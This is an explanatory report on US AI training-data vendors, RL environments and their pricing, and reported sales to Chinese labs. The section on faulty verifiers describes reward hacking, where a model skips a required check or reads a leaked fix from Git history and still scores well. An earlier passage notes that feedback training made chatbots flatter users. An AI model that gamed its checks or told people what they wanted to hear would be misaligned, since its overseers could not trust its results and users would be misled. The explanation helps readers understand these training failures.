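# The October 2026 report on American sales of AI training data to China

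## AI training data and the companies that sell it

In October 2026, a report warned that American companies' sales of AI training data to China put national security and US technological leadership at risk. The conservative news site Townhall covered it on 26 October in *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (Christensen, 2026), and identified it in the article's keywords as the "CASE report". The data consists mostly of exercises, with answers and marking schemes, that AI companies buy to improve their models at particular kinds of work.

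The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) defines training as the process in which a model learns to perform tasks through exposure to very large bodies of text, images, audio or video. Developers first train a chatbot largely on text from the web. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably follow instructions or complete spreadsheet tasks. Developers work on these abilities in a second stage, called post-training. The web is much less useful for this stage because hardly anyone publishes, for example, the small decisions an accountant makes while closing the books. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that people have to construct most of the material for post-training from scratch. Companies that make this material and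 sell it to AI labs are called data vendors.

Little of this is personal data, though the two are easy to confuse. When brokers sell Americans' location histories or genomes, the worry is what a foreign government could learn about those people. A set of spreadsheet exercises reveals nothing about anyone, so the concern is instead what a model can do after training on it. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, points out that the Justice Department's rule on bulk personal data expressly excludes data that "does not relate to an individual". Some products are harder to classify. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an account of the Chinese data trade, gives prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for a single record that includes a user's actions in an app. Such a record is training data, but it may also be personal data, depending on what the seller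 removes.

Distillation is something else again: training a model on the outputs of a stronger model.

### Demonstrations and ratings

One of the trade's older and simpler products is the expert demonstration, a worked answer that a skilled person writes for a model to imitate. For example, a lawyer drafts a memo, or a programmer fixes a bug and explains the fix. In a process called supervised fine-tuning, the lab then adjusts the model so that, given the same question, it assigns a higher probability to each successive word of the expert's answer. This works quickly, but a person has to write every answer.

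Rating answers takes less work from the annotator, who reads two or more of the model's answers to the same question and picks the better one, sometimes with a note on why. The lab can use many thousands of these choices to train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer, then use those predictions to score new answers without a human. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, turned raw language models into agreeable chatbots. But Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, cites work from February 2026 in which badly run feedback training led chatbots to tell people what they wanted to hear.

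Cheap annotation leads to errors of a more basic kind. In 2022 Surge AI, now one of the largest vendors, relabelled a Google dataset that sorted Reddit posts by emotion. According to Contrary Research, Google had sent the posts to workers in India, and Surge's own staff judged 30% of the labels severely wrong. The original annotators had labelled a sarcastic post about cold McDonald's as love. Surge had an obvious interest in that result, but it is plausible.

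Vendors have since moved to more skilled work. In a talk transcribed in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Brendan Foody, chief executive of the vendor Mercor, says demand shifted in about 2024 from crowds of low-skilled annotators to teams of lawyers, doctors, bankers and engineers. Pay rose with that shift. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October. Contrary Research reports that most of Surge's competitors in ordinary labelling use workers in poorer countries at about $5 an hour.

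### Inside an RL environment

A model trained on demonstrations learns to copy the answers it is shown. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task without an answer to copy, a check scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind the high scores more likely. An RL environment consists of the simulated software in which the model practises, its tasks, and the checks that score each attempt. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at startups and AI labs for the research group Epoch AI. They describe environments that imitate Airbnb, Excel and the Bloomberg terminal that financial traders use. Others consist of a code repository with a bug in it.

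A training environment has four parts. The first is software that behaves like the real product, so that buttons work, searches return listings and saved files stay saved. The second is its contents, which Foody calls the "world", meaning all the emails, slides and documents that a real project would have accumulated. The third is a set of tasks, which are instructions such as "find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for these dates". The fourth is the verifier, the program or scoring guide that decides whether an attempt succeeded. For code, the verifier can run the tests. For a legal memo, it is usually a rubric, a list of things a good answer must contain, which another AI model applies. Barber and Denain report that one copy of Excel might support hundreds of tasks, while coding environments more often contain a single task each.

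Suppose the software is a copy of an accounting program with a mailbox attached. The task is to enter a supplier's invoice and schedule the payment if the invoice matches the purchase order. The verifier is a script that checks the program's database afterwards and returns 1 if the entry is right and 0 otherwise.

The model tries the task eight times. Its attempts differ, because a language model chooses each word with some randomness. Two succeed and six fail, so the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Training then compares each attempt with that mean:

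- a success scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 above it
- a failure scores 0 − 0.25, or 0.25 below it

These figures set the direction and strength of the adjustment. Training makes every step in the two successful attempts somewhat more probable and every step in the six failures somewhat less probable. The two sides balance (2 × 0.75 = 6 × 0.25), so the only effect is a shift from the behaviour in the failed attempts towards the behaviour in the successful ones. Nobody has told the model how to enter an invoice or which step mattered. Not knowing which step mattered is one reason the method needs so many attempts on so many tasks.

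Suppose that after some rounds the model succeeds on six of eight attempts. The mean score is now 0.75, so each success is only 0.25 above the mean and changes the model less. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the mean and the adjustment is zero. Barber and Denain explain this using GRPO, a widely used algorithm of this family, in which comparing attempts at a task provides no information if they all get the same score.

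Labs pay partly for difficulty. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model passes at least 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A model that passes a task 2% of the time has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts and a 92% chance in 128, compared with only 15% in eight. One interviewee's lab might discard a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%. As the model improves, fewer tasks remain useful, so the lab goes back to the vendor for harder ones.

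An environment can also yield demonstrations, since a lab can save the successful attempts and train a model to copy them. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs behind the frontier tend to do this because large-scale RL is hard to run. Vendors often cannot tell whether a customer is using an environment for RL or to collect demonstrations.

### When the verifier is wrong

If the script in the invoice example checked only that the program shows the invoice as scheduled for payment, without looking at the purchase order, it would pass one of the six failed attempts, which scheduled the payment without checking anything. The verifier would then report three successes in eight attempts, for a mean of 0.375, and each success would score 0.625 above the mean. The careless attempt would get as much reinforcement as each of the two careful ones. Skipping the check is also easier than doing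 it, so the careless route is likely to crowd out the careful one as training continues, and the measured success rate will rise throughout.

Rejecting a correct entry also does harm. If the script rejects one of the two correct entries because its date is in an unexpected format, the mean falls to 0.125 and that entry scores 0.125 below the mean, so training pushes the model away from a correct answer.

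Researchers call the first problem reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to it as the most important mark of a good environment. In a standard case, a coding task is built on a project's real history and the repository still contains the later commit that fixed the bug, so the model can look up the fix. Such leaks are common even in large companies' work. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the environments that the Chinese company Xiaomi released with its MiMo v2.6 model had leaks in their Git logs. Well-known tests have also had faults. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, long the standard coding benchmark, and 虎嗅网 cites a check of 138 of the benchmark's tasks that found substantive problems in 59.4%.

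A lab that buys bad environments may therefore end up with a worse model than if it had bought nothing, so the number of datasets sold may overstate how much the buyers gained.

### Mercor's simulated firms

Most commercial environments are confidential, but Mercor has published one large suite in full, which shows what expensive environments are like. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes how 256 professionals from Mercor's network built the suite. They averaged 12.9 years of experience and included former McKinsey and BCG consultants, bankers from Morgan Stanley and Citigroup, and corporate lawyers from Disney.

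The professionals worked in teams, each on a project scenario that resembled its members' past work. Members took roles such as partner or associate, and one expert played the client. Over five to ten days, they emailed each other, did the research, argued over drafts and produced the spreadsheets and slide decks a client would expect. The resulting material became the "world". Each of the 33 worlds has 166 files on average, along with copies of nine everyday applications, including mail, chat, calendar and spreadsheets.

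The experts then wrote 480 tasks, split evenly between investment banking, consulting and law. They tested drafts on the leading models at the time and revised the drafts based on the models' answers. One of the shorter tasks is to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio from a share price in one file and earnings in another. For each task, the experts also wrote a reference answer and a rubric of one to ten statements, about four on average, that are each either true or false of the model's answer. An attempt passes only if every statement is true.

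To check the tasks, experts who had not seen them before worked through 96 from scratch, and the team found a minor fault to fix in a tenth of those. An AI model applies the rubrics, so Vidgen and colleagues compared 747 of its verdicts with human ones. It wrongly passed 7 of the 535 statements that humans had marked false and wrongly failed 4 of the 212 they had marked true. These error rates are low, but if the errors were independent, a correct answer graded on four statements would still wrongly fail about 7% of the time. The errors may well not be independent, however, and the same model correctly graded all 480 of the experts' reference answers.

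*BankerToolBench* (2026), a rival test of banking work, criticizes the banking tasks as unrealistic because they take a person only 1.36 hours on average, only 17% of them require a file as output, and the typical rubric has fewer than three criteria. Vidgen and colleagues had already partly answered this criticism by pointing out that a single correct number may depend on many intermediate steps. But a junior banker produces mostly documents, so the criticism about files seems fair.

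Foody says that training on such material improves a model a lot. Mercor trained GLM 4.7, which its Chinese developer Zhipu publishes for anyone to use, on 1,800 tasks of this type with about $500,000 of computing. The model's score on corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%, and it also improved on tests without the simulated files. Mercor, which sells this kind of data, reported these results in a talk to prospective customers, and the largest gain was on the kind of task the model had trained on. Still, few other public figures show how a known amount of this data affects a specific model.

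### How the business works

Sales rarely end with one delivery. According to Dagher, a lab runs experiments, finds what its model still cannot do, and comes back for more data. Kourabi and Patel report that contracts tend to last at least a quarter, and Barber and Denain heard of contracts worth from six figures to seven or more per quarter. The vendor learns from each round which tasks were too easy and which verifiers leaked, and it keeps some of that knowledge regardless of who owns the finished data.

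Quality control limits how fast a vendor can grow. One founder told Barber and Denain that it was "the number one bottleneck" and that finding experts was easier. This was one founder's opinion, though others they interviewed broadly agreed; Dagher presents it as Epoch AI's conclusion. Contractors on piecework have a strong incentive to let a chatbot do the job, so someone has to check for this. Foody says Mercor tests its verifiers by running the customer's model ten times on a task, scoring the attempts, and having people and AI systems check that the scores reflect the quality of the work. 虎嗅网 reports that Chinese labs now run their own tests of what a purchased dataset adds to a model, and blacklist vendors whose data is poor.

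Prices vary widely. Kourabi and Patel put a simple copy of a website at about $20,000, while one of Barber and Denain's interviewees gave figures around $300,000 for a high-quality copy of something as complex as the workplace chat program Slack. Single tasks mostly cost between $200 and $2,000, though Foody quotes a wider range of $50 to $10,000. He explains that ten hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour comes to $1,500 before any margin. Labs pay these prices because computing is expensive too. The startup Mechanize estimates that RL training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, so a lab that saves a few hundred dollars by buying a poor task may waste more than that on computing.

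Foody describes three ways to buy from Mercor. Most commonly, customers order custom tasks at a price per task, and he says some frontier labs might order 50,000 a month. (At $2,000 each, that would be $1.2 billion a year from one customer, more than half of Mercor's current annualized revenue, so either the usual price is lower or such months are rare.) Customers can also buy ready-made datasets, on which Mercor has spent hundreds of millions of dollars and which it sells to several customers. Newer and smaller labs tend to buy these, since it makes little sense for each of them to pay for the same data to be made separately. Mercor also hires out experts by the hour, though less than it used to.

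Exclusivity affects the price of a dataset more than almost anything else. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs roughly four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. Exclusivity costs more because the vendor gives up the chance to sell the same files again. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) calls the property that makes resale possible nonrivalry, meaning that one buyer's use of a dataset does not use it up. A vendor that expects more than four or five customers for a dataset therefore earns more by selling to all of them, since each sale after the first costs it very little. Commercially, a lab in Beijing is one more customer for a dataset that already exists. An exclusive deal prevents the vendor from reselling those particular files, but it does not stop the vendor from using the skills it acquired to build something similar for the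 next customer.

AI labs are sensitive about their data orders because the orders can reveal their priorities. A competitor that learned of an order for 5,000 tasks in chip design could infer something about the buyer's plans without seeing a single task. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, then a leading vendor, and according to Contrary Research, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI ended their contracts with Scale. Kourabi and Patel say the labs did not want Meta to have access to the data they most wanted. Some labs have also built their own data teams, partly to avoid paying vendors' margins and partly to keep their priorities private.

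### How large the market is

Nobody has a reliable estimate of the size of the whole market. Contrary Research, in a profile of Surge updated in August 2026, gives estimates that differ by a factor of more than twenty. Conventional market reports value data labelling at $2.6 billion for 2026. Another estimate starts with the roughly $700 billion that the largest American cloud companies are investing this year. It assumes that half of this goes to computing and that spending on data equals 10 to 20% of the computing spending, which gives $35 to $70 billion.

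The high estimate deserves little weight. Its last step comes from the chief executive of Turing, which sells data, and the calculation applies a ratio based on AI companies' expenses to the construction budgets of firms that also build data centres for other customers. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in a year, and Barber and Denain compare that with a projected $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. The resulting ratio is rough because the companies differ in size, but it is nearer to 5% than to 20%.

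The low estimate fails a simpler test. Contrary Research collects revenue figures for the main vendors, all of them American:

| Vendor | Revenue | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $2 billion, gross | annual rate, mid-2026 |
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion | 2024 |
| Handshake (AI business) | $1 billion, gross | annual rate, 2026 |
| Scale AI | $870 million | 2024 |
| micro1 | $500 million, gross | annual rate, August 2026 |
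| Turing | about $300 million | annual recurring revenue, date not given |

These figures add up to nearly $6 billion, more than twice the market reports' estimates for the entire industry. The sum combines different years, and Scale has lost major customers since 2024, so it is only a rough guide to the industry's size. A total in the high single-digit billions seems a reasonable guess for 2026. The $500 million or more a year that press reports attribute to six Chinese labs would be a minority of that total, though not a trivial one.

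"Gross" revenue also needs care, because it includes money that the company passes on to contractors. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, relays a report by The Information on a Mercor financial document. According to that report, Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, and about two-thirds of Mercor's revenue went to contractors. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That would be about $1.5 billion a year, which fits an annual rate of $2 billion fairly well.

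Dagher writes that four US companies hold more than 75% of the market "by one industry count", and he infers that their know-how is hard to replace. The market share is plausible given the figures above, but the inference is open to more doubt. Kourabi and Patel counted over 35 companies selling RL environments in January 2026, most with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Newcomers can also grow quickly. An unnamed source told The Information that Fleet, an environment specialist, had gone from $1 million to more than $60 million in annualised revenue in under a year. AfterQuery's valuation rose from $300 million in April to a reported $3.2 billion in September, according to 钛媒体's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*. In an earlier column for The Information, Stephanie Palazzolo doubted that any of these startups has a lasting advantage over the others, and Contrary Research has much the same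 doubt about micro1, which grew with little capital. China also has its own vendors, including UniPat, which was less than a year old when reports in September had it raising money at a $2.5 billion valuation, with Alibaba as the rumoured lead investor.

A refusal by a few American firms to sell would set Chinese labs back considerably if the skill is scarce, but would mostly just delay them if a well-funded startup can acquire it within a year. At least one large vendor, Scale AI, says it already refuses. In *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, Fenkell (2026) states that the company has a long-standing policy against selling data to Chinese labs and has turned down revenue because of it. Scale also sells to the US military, so the policy is good for its business as well. Fenkell complains that others in the industry will sell to any buyer.

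## 2025 to spring 2026: first signs of sales to Chinese labs

Until the summer of 2026, there was little public evidence that data vendors were selling to Chinese labs. Vendors seldom name their customers, and Chinese labs publish their training methods in some detail but don't name their suppliers. The available evidence came from a trade columnist, a policy group's white paper, one paragraph in a SemiAnalysis article, and an American researcher's notes from a trip to China.

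### Appen, Sapien and a white paper

The first company to attract notice was Appen, an Australian firm and one of the oldest in data labelling. In a column for The Information, probably from the spring of 2025, Stephanie Palazzolo reported that Appen was doing more and more work for Chinese AI developers. She explained that customers had cut their spending on labelling from time to time, that Scale AI had missed its revenue and profit targets for the previous year, and that labelling companies were looking for income in new countries or in consulting. Appen's case shows that Chinese labs were willing to pay a foreign vendor, but it is not evidence about American vendors.

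Sapien AI, which hires people to collect and tag data, was hiring in China at about the same time. *The race to create AI applications is creating demand for training data* (Feng and Cao, 2025), a radio report for NPR, described rows of people clicking at screens in a Sapien centre in a new office building in northeast China. Rachel Hovde, in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (2025), notes that the company began in Canada, has its headquarters in San Francisco and employs labellers in many countries, particularly China. She gives two reasons for a vendor to open an office there. The Chinese government wants the industry to grow and often helps with cheap loans and office space. Chinese AI companies are also large potential customers, and government rules sometimes require them to use data processed in mainland China.

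Hovde is policy director of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. She wrote her white paper, dated 24 September 2025, mainly for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. She names three risks. Foreign investors could use a stake in an American vendor to gain access to valuable datasets, or to the secrets of the labs the vendor works with. American labs could come to depend on vendors controlled by a foreign competitor, which might withhold data or slip faulty examples into it. And foreign competitors could take over the world market, leaving the United States unable to control or monitor one of the main inputs to AI.

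In that list Hovde writes of "foreign competitors" without naming China, though the rest of the paper leaves little doubt that she means China. The three risks do not include American companies selling data to Chinese labs, which she discusses on the last page. There she writes that US vendors commonly sell abroad, that a number of them run labelling operations in China aimed at the Chinese market, and that much of this activity lies outside BIS's authority. She gives no figures. She advises BIS to get to know the companies, teach them the export rules and consider whether to control their more sophisticated software. She also warns that some future datasets might contain know-how that is already under export control.

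Hovde's worry about market dominance is a reason not to ban sales. If the danger is that Chinese vendors will take over, each Chinese contract an American firm turns down is an opening for a local rival. She proposes encouraging deals with most foreign partners while keeping competitors away from work critical to the most advanced models. It is unclear what she would do about a vendor selling ordinary coding tasks to Beijing.

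### SemiAnalysis on Surge, Moonshot and Zhipu

On 6 January 2026 Kourabi and Patel wrote that most vendors' revenue came from western labs. But they thought Surge was also selling to Chinese labs such as Moonshot, a Beijing startup that makes the Kimi models, and Zhipu, which now goes by Z.ai. They also believed that access to these RL environments had "played a huge part" in the gains of two models from the autumn of 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Zhipu's GLM-4.6.

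They offered almost no support for either claim. They hedged both ("we think", "we believe") and cited no contract, price, document or even unnamed source, though they may well have heard it from someone in the trade. Their only argument was that when a developer advertises that its model has become better at office work, such as slide decks or spreadsheets, the improvement comes directly from more RL training. That may be true, but a lab can do more RL training with environments it built itself.

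The companies' own publications are of limited help here. Moonshot did not disclose the training methods or datasets behind K2 Thinking, and the most detailed account relevant to GLM-4.6 is the technical report on its predecessor. The best available evidence is therefore how the two companies trained the models that came just before.

In *GLM-4.5* (2025), Zhipu describes a process that relies heavily on software. For coding, it collected bug reports and pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) from the code-sharing site GitHub and turned them into tasks with automatic tests. For web search, it generated some questions by machine and had people help make others, by taking facts from several web pages and obscuring some of them. For tool use it went through four steps:

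1. It gathered real tools and had language models simulate more.
2. It had models write tasks that required those tools.
3. It had "existing" models attempt the tasks. (Zhipu does not say whose models these were.)
4. It had several judge models check each attempt, and kept only the successful ones as examples to copy.

Zhipu also had annotators compare the model's answers and pick the better ones. In science, it found in tests on a smaller model that RL on a small set of expert-checked multiple-choice questions worked much better than RL on data of mixed quality. Zhipu does not say who these annotators and experts were or who employed them, and its account of post-training names no vendor.

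Moonshot made training data for the original Kimi K2 in much the same way. It collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub, used models to create over 20,000 more, and generated thousands of simulated agents with tasks and rubrics. One model played the user, a simulator produced the tools' replies, and a judge model removed attempts that failed the rubric. Moonshot's own data team wrote some of the harder instructions and rubrics. Some of the mathematics and science questions came from "expert annotation", again with no indication of whose experts they were.

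If either company was buying from Surge at that time, the purchases most likely involved the unnamed experts. That no vendor is named proves very little, since labs everywhere keep their data orders secret. Still, both companies could clearly produce training tasks in bulk without a vendor.

Coding is the field where this is easiest, as Kourabi and Patel explain in the same article. A public project called SWE-rebench starts from about 450,000 pull requests. Software keeps the ones that solved a clearly described problem and came with tests. A language model works out how to install each program, and the software then runs the tests before and after the original programmer's fix. If at least one test fails before the fix, and all the tests that failed then pass, the pull request becomes a task with a ready-made verifier. About 21,000 survive, just under 5%. DeepSeek used 24,667 tasks extracted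 from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. At the $200 to $2,000 that vendors usually charge for a task, that many would have cost between $5 million and $49 million. (Purchased tasks are presumably better on average, because a person has usually checked them.)

The gains also have other possible causes. The Decoder pointed out that Moonshot gave the original Kimi K2 no special training in reasoning through a problem at length before answering. K2 Thinking has such a reasoning mode, which alone would probably have raised its scores a good deal, whoever supplied the tasks. Anthropic has also accused Moonshot of distilling its Claude models, which would be another source of improvement.

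Zhipu released GLM-4.6 only about two months after GLM-4.5. Vincent Chow reported in the South China Morning Post that, by Zhipu's own figures, the new model improved on all eight of the coding, reasoning and agent benchmarks it used. Zhipu would probably have had to order any custom data behind those gains before GLM-4.5 came out, although it could have received a ready-made dataset immediately. In *Z.ai GLM-4.6*, Zhipu researcher Zhang (2025) told an engineering conference that a good coding agent depends on training with whole code repositories, evaluation with realistic work, and RL that can handle slow tools. A company researcher would be unlikely to credit a supplier in a public talk, but these are reasonable explanations for better coding scores.

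A lab's improvement in one area does not show that it bought data for that area, either. Zhipu found that training GLM-4.5 with RL on web search and software tasks also improved its general tool use and its performance on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line.

Mercor's experiment in training GLM 4.7 on Mercor's own tasks is the best reason to take the SemiAnalysis claim seriously, because it shows that data of the kind vendors sell can change a Zhipu model substantially. It also provides slight evidence against the claim. GLM 4.7, a later model than GLM-4.6, scored only 4.7% on corporate law before Mercor trained it, so whatever Zhipu had bought by then probably did not include much legal work of this type. The experiment provides no evidence about whether Zhipu had bought coding environments.

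By February 2026 Zhipu was using environments on a larger scale. *GLM-5* (2026) describes constructing a large number of them, more than for GLM-4.5, with an emphasis on long, realistic tasks. Zhipu used them to collect good attempts for the model to copy, as labs behind the frontier reportedly tend to do. "Constructing" suggests that Zhipu built them in-house, but a lab might also use the word for environments it assembled partly from purchased material.

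This evidence makes it plausible that Surge sold to the two labs, but it is a guess that the sales played a huge part in the models' gains.

### What Chinese labs can buy at home

A Chinese lab has less reason to buy data from American companies if it can get the same data in China. Published assessments of China's data supply seem at first to contradict each other. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, lists data, talent and energy among the resources that let Chinese developers rival American ones, and names computing power as the resource they lack. But in his Lawfare article, Dagher cites CNAS for the view that China's data industry is immature. He also quotes a Zhipu cofounder who complained in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, that the country's high-quality data is "fragmented and scattered".

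These judgments are compatible if one separates raw data from finished training data. China has a vast amount of raw data, but making good exercises for post-training takes practice. Dagher adds that it also takes computing power, because vendors now use leading models to generate data and to judge other models' attempts. Mercor's chief executive says the company spends more on tokens, the units AI companies use to bill for their models, than on its employees. A Chinese vendor has less computing power and no official access to Claude, so it starts at a disadvantage here too.

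The most detailed official description of the supply is *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a staff brief from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Beijing has promoted exchanges where organizations can list datasets for sale, and the exchanges' share of transactions rose from under 5% in 2021 to around 20% in 2024. But the listings are often duplicates or of low quality, and most data is still sold through private deals. Estimates of the whole market exceed 200 billion yuan (about $30 billion) a year, while even the largest exchanges handle only a few billion yuan each. The market estimates cover all kinds of business data, so they aren't comparable to the revenue of companies like Mercor and Surge.

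The government is trying to improve matters. Its National Data Administration is working with 26 ministries on datasets for different industries, and it reported more than 500 petabytes of "high-quality" data by September 2025. A new standard grades datasets partly on whether they measurably improve a model, which is the right test. The volume is less informative, because a few thousand well-made tasks take up almost no space, while 500 petabytes of sensor readings would not teach a model to close a company's books. Baidu has also set up hubs that employ thousands of people to label data.

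China's real strength is in physical industry. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's staff paper *Two Loops* (2026) argues that using AI across Chinese factories generates proprietary industrial data, and that cheap open models make this process less and less dependent on the best chips. The later brief describes state-funded centres in several cities where people train humanoid robots. American chip controls may do little to stop this industrial work, but the work is of little use to a lab that wants to sell a coding assistant or an AI financial analyst.

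Data about office work and online behaviour is harder to get. Much of it belongs to the big internet companies, which regard it as a competitive advantage and have been wary of state-run exchanges since the government's crackdown on the industry in 2020. WeChat and Douyin do not share data externally, according to The Next Web's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026). Startups such as Moonshot and Zhipu have no platform comparable to Tencent's WeChat, which may be one reason startups appear in the first reports of foreign purchases.

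Chinese labs also face a shortage of text in their own language. The Next Web puts Chinese at 1.3% of web content, against 49% for English. Beijing's plan for national AI datasets runs to 2028. The shortage mainly affects the first stage of training, but it somewhat affects the later one too. A lab that wants to sell its model abroad needs it to handle English contracts, American accounting rules and software such as Salesforce, and the people who know these best are mostly outside China.

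Remler (2026) explains in *Red Lines*, another CNAS study, that Chinese regulations require developers to use lawfully sourced training data and to screen it for copyright, personal information and banned content. Data that a vendor has made to order has a clear origin, which ought to make compliance easier. But the requirement Hovde mentions, to use data processed in mainland China, discourages imports, and it may explain why some vendors opened labelling centres there.

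Cost is probably a reason to buy, at least for smaller labs that can use ready-made datasets. Kourabi and Patel also expected demand to grow. Most Chinese labs had only begun to scale up RL at the start of 2026. They estimated that Alibaba's Qwen team was using about 5% as much computing on post-training as on pre-training. Chinese venture capital firms were trying to build local vendors that would charge less than western ones.

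### Lambert's visits to the labs

In the spring of 2026 Nathan Lambert asked people at the labs directly. Lambert writes about open AI models and is a post-training lead at the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, according to AI Proem's *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*. He published his own account, *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, on Interconnects in May. In 36 hours in Beijing he visited Zhipu, Moonshot, Meituan, Xiaomi, 01.ai and Tsinghua University. He also spoke with people from Alibaba's Qwen team and Ant Group.

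He and his companions had heard of American labs paying more than $10 million for a single environment. That is far above the prices Barber and Denain collected, so it may refer to an environment with a large set of tasks. They wanted to know whether Chinese labs were buying the same products from US companies or whether China had a similar industry. The researchers told them that China had a data industry but its quality was relatively poor, so it was often better to make the data or environments themselves. Researchers spent a meaningful part of their own time on this, and bigger companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba could have in-house labelling teams.

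Lambert's observations lend some support to the view that American sales matter little. Labs that build their own environments do not need Surge, and he saw a general preference among Chinese technology companies for building over buying. Many of the labs' core contributors are students, and he found them more willing than their American counterparts to do unglamorous work for the sake of the final model. That willingness suits them to building environments, which includes writing and debugging verifiers.

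But poor domestic vendors would also drive a lab with money to foreign ones. Researchers who copy a spreadsheet program have less time for research, and few computer science students could write a good rubric for a bond prospectus. So the same answer is consistent with independence in coding and with strong demand for American data in law, finance or medicine.

Lambert does not say whether anyone admitted or denied buying from the United States. The people he met may not have known. He writes that Chinese researchers often treat the business side of AI as somebody else's concern, and he lists data sellers among the topics that Americans discuss and they do not. They may also have been careful around an American guest. One reader, who claimed to work at one of the labs, commented on the post that the labs' rivalry was fiercer than Lambert believed and that people had perhaps not wanted to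 show it to a visitor. Purchases from a US vendor would be at least as sensitive. His account is good evidence that labs make many environments themselves, but weak evidence about what else they buy.

The researchers did complain openly about chips. Every lab wanted more of them from Nvidia, which fits CNAS's view that computing power is the tighter constraint.

### The breach at Mercor

A lab might also get American training data without any vendor agreeing to sell it. On 30 March 2026, a hacking group calling itself Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes of data from Mercor. According to Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, written for the newsletter ChinaTalk the following week, the stolen data allegedly included candidates' profiles and personal details, video interviews with experts, source code and other company secrets. The asking price was reportedly $1 million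 for non-exclusive use. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor within days, reportedly because it feared the breach had exposed how labs develop their models.

Trent Kannegieter, a Yale law student who previously worked at an AI startup, compares the price with the more than $1.5 million a day that Mercor was then paying its contractors. The whole collection therefore cost less than Mercor paid them every 16 hours. If it contained the output of even a modest share of Mercor's projects, it would have been a great bargain.

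That is very uncertain, since Kannegieter says no outsider knew how much of the haul was annotated data rather than data about the experts. The size is not much of a guide because video files are large. Recorded interviews could account for most of the four terabytes, and they would teach a model very little about corporate law. The theft of personal details, reportedly including some Social Security numbers, is serious for the contractors, but it is a different problem from a leak of training data.

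Kannegieter nonetheless expects companies close behind the leading labs, "especially in China", to try to obtain such data, from this breach or a later one. He notes that Anthropic had recently accused Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek of distilling Claude on a large scale, and argues that a company prepared to do that might not hesitate to use a stolen dataset. He cites no evidence that any Chinese lab bought or used Mercor's files. If labs could buy similar datasets openly from American vendors, they also had less need to deal with criminals, and stolen files come without a vendor's continuing support.

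His broader point, that vendors are a weak link, does not depend on who bought the files. A lab may guard its own systems closely and still send its most revealing orders to a young company that serves several of its rivals and manages tens of thousands of contractors. Kannegieter wants the US government to give such vendors the kind of security help that the National Security Agency already offers defence contractors. He also fears that companies will have less reason to make expensive data if others can train on it without paying. He argues that control over chips becomes more important if rivals can copy models and steal data.

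## August 2026: how large the trade was reported to be

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones, which alarmed officials in Washington. According to Dagher, the White House began considering a ban on business use of Chinese models, and Congress stepped up its investigations of American companies that used them. The US government also accused Moonshot and other Chinese firms of copying American models and threatened sanctions. Beijing called the threats baseless on 27 July, according to The Straits Times' *China accuses US AI firms of using its data* (2026). The Chinese commerce ministry added that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that a US agency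 meanwhile began mapping how Chinese companies legally rent Nvidia chips abroad.

Officials were thinking about copied outputs and rented chips when Forbes published an investigation by Anna Tong on 5 August into American companies' sales of training data to Chinese labs. Until then, the best-known claim about such sales was SemiAnalysis's hedged remark about Surge. Forbes had revenue figures, messages and project documents. Dagher discusses these sales immediately after Kimi K3, but he cites no purchase of data for that model.

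### Four vendors and their Chinese customers

*The $500M Side Door*, an article in the newsletter Roko's Basilisk about the Forbes story, describes a machine learning conference in Seoul. Sales teams from the largest American vendors expected to meet their usual American customers there, and found Chinese labs with lists of what they wanted. Tencent had prepared a request for data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems.

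Finance is an obvious gap for a lab staffed mostly by computer scientists. "Self-improving AI" presumably means tasks in AI research and engineering. Cybersecurity is the most sensitive item, because a model that can find holes in software can help attackers as well as defenders. The request shows only what Tencent wanted, and the newsletter ChinaTalk's own investigation, published on 11 November, did not establish that any of the reported sales covered cybersecurity or biology, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). ChinaTalk cautioned that training on coding work does not necessarily give a model hacking skills.

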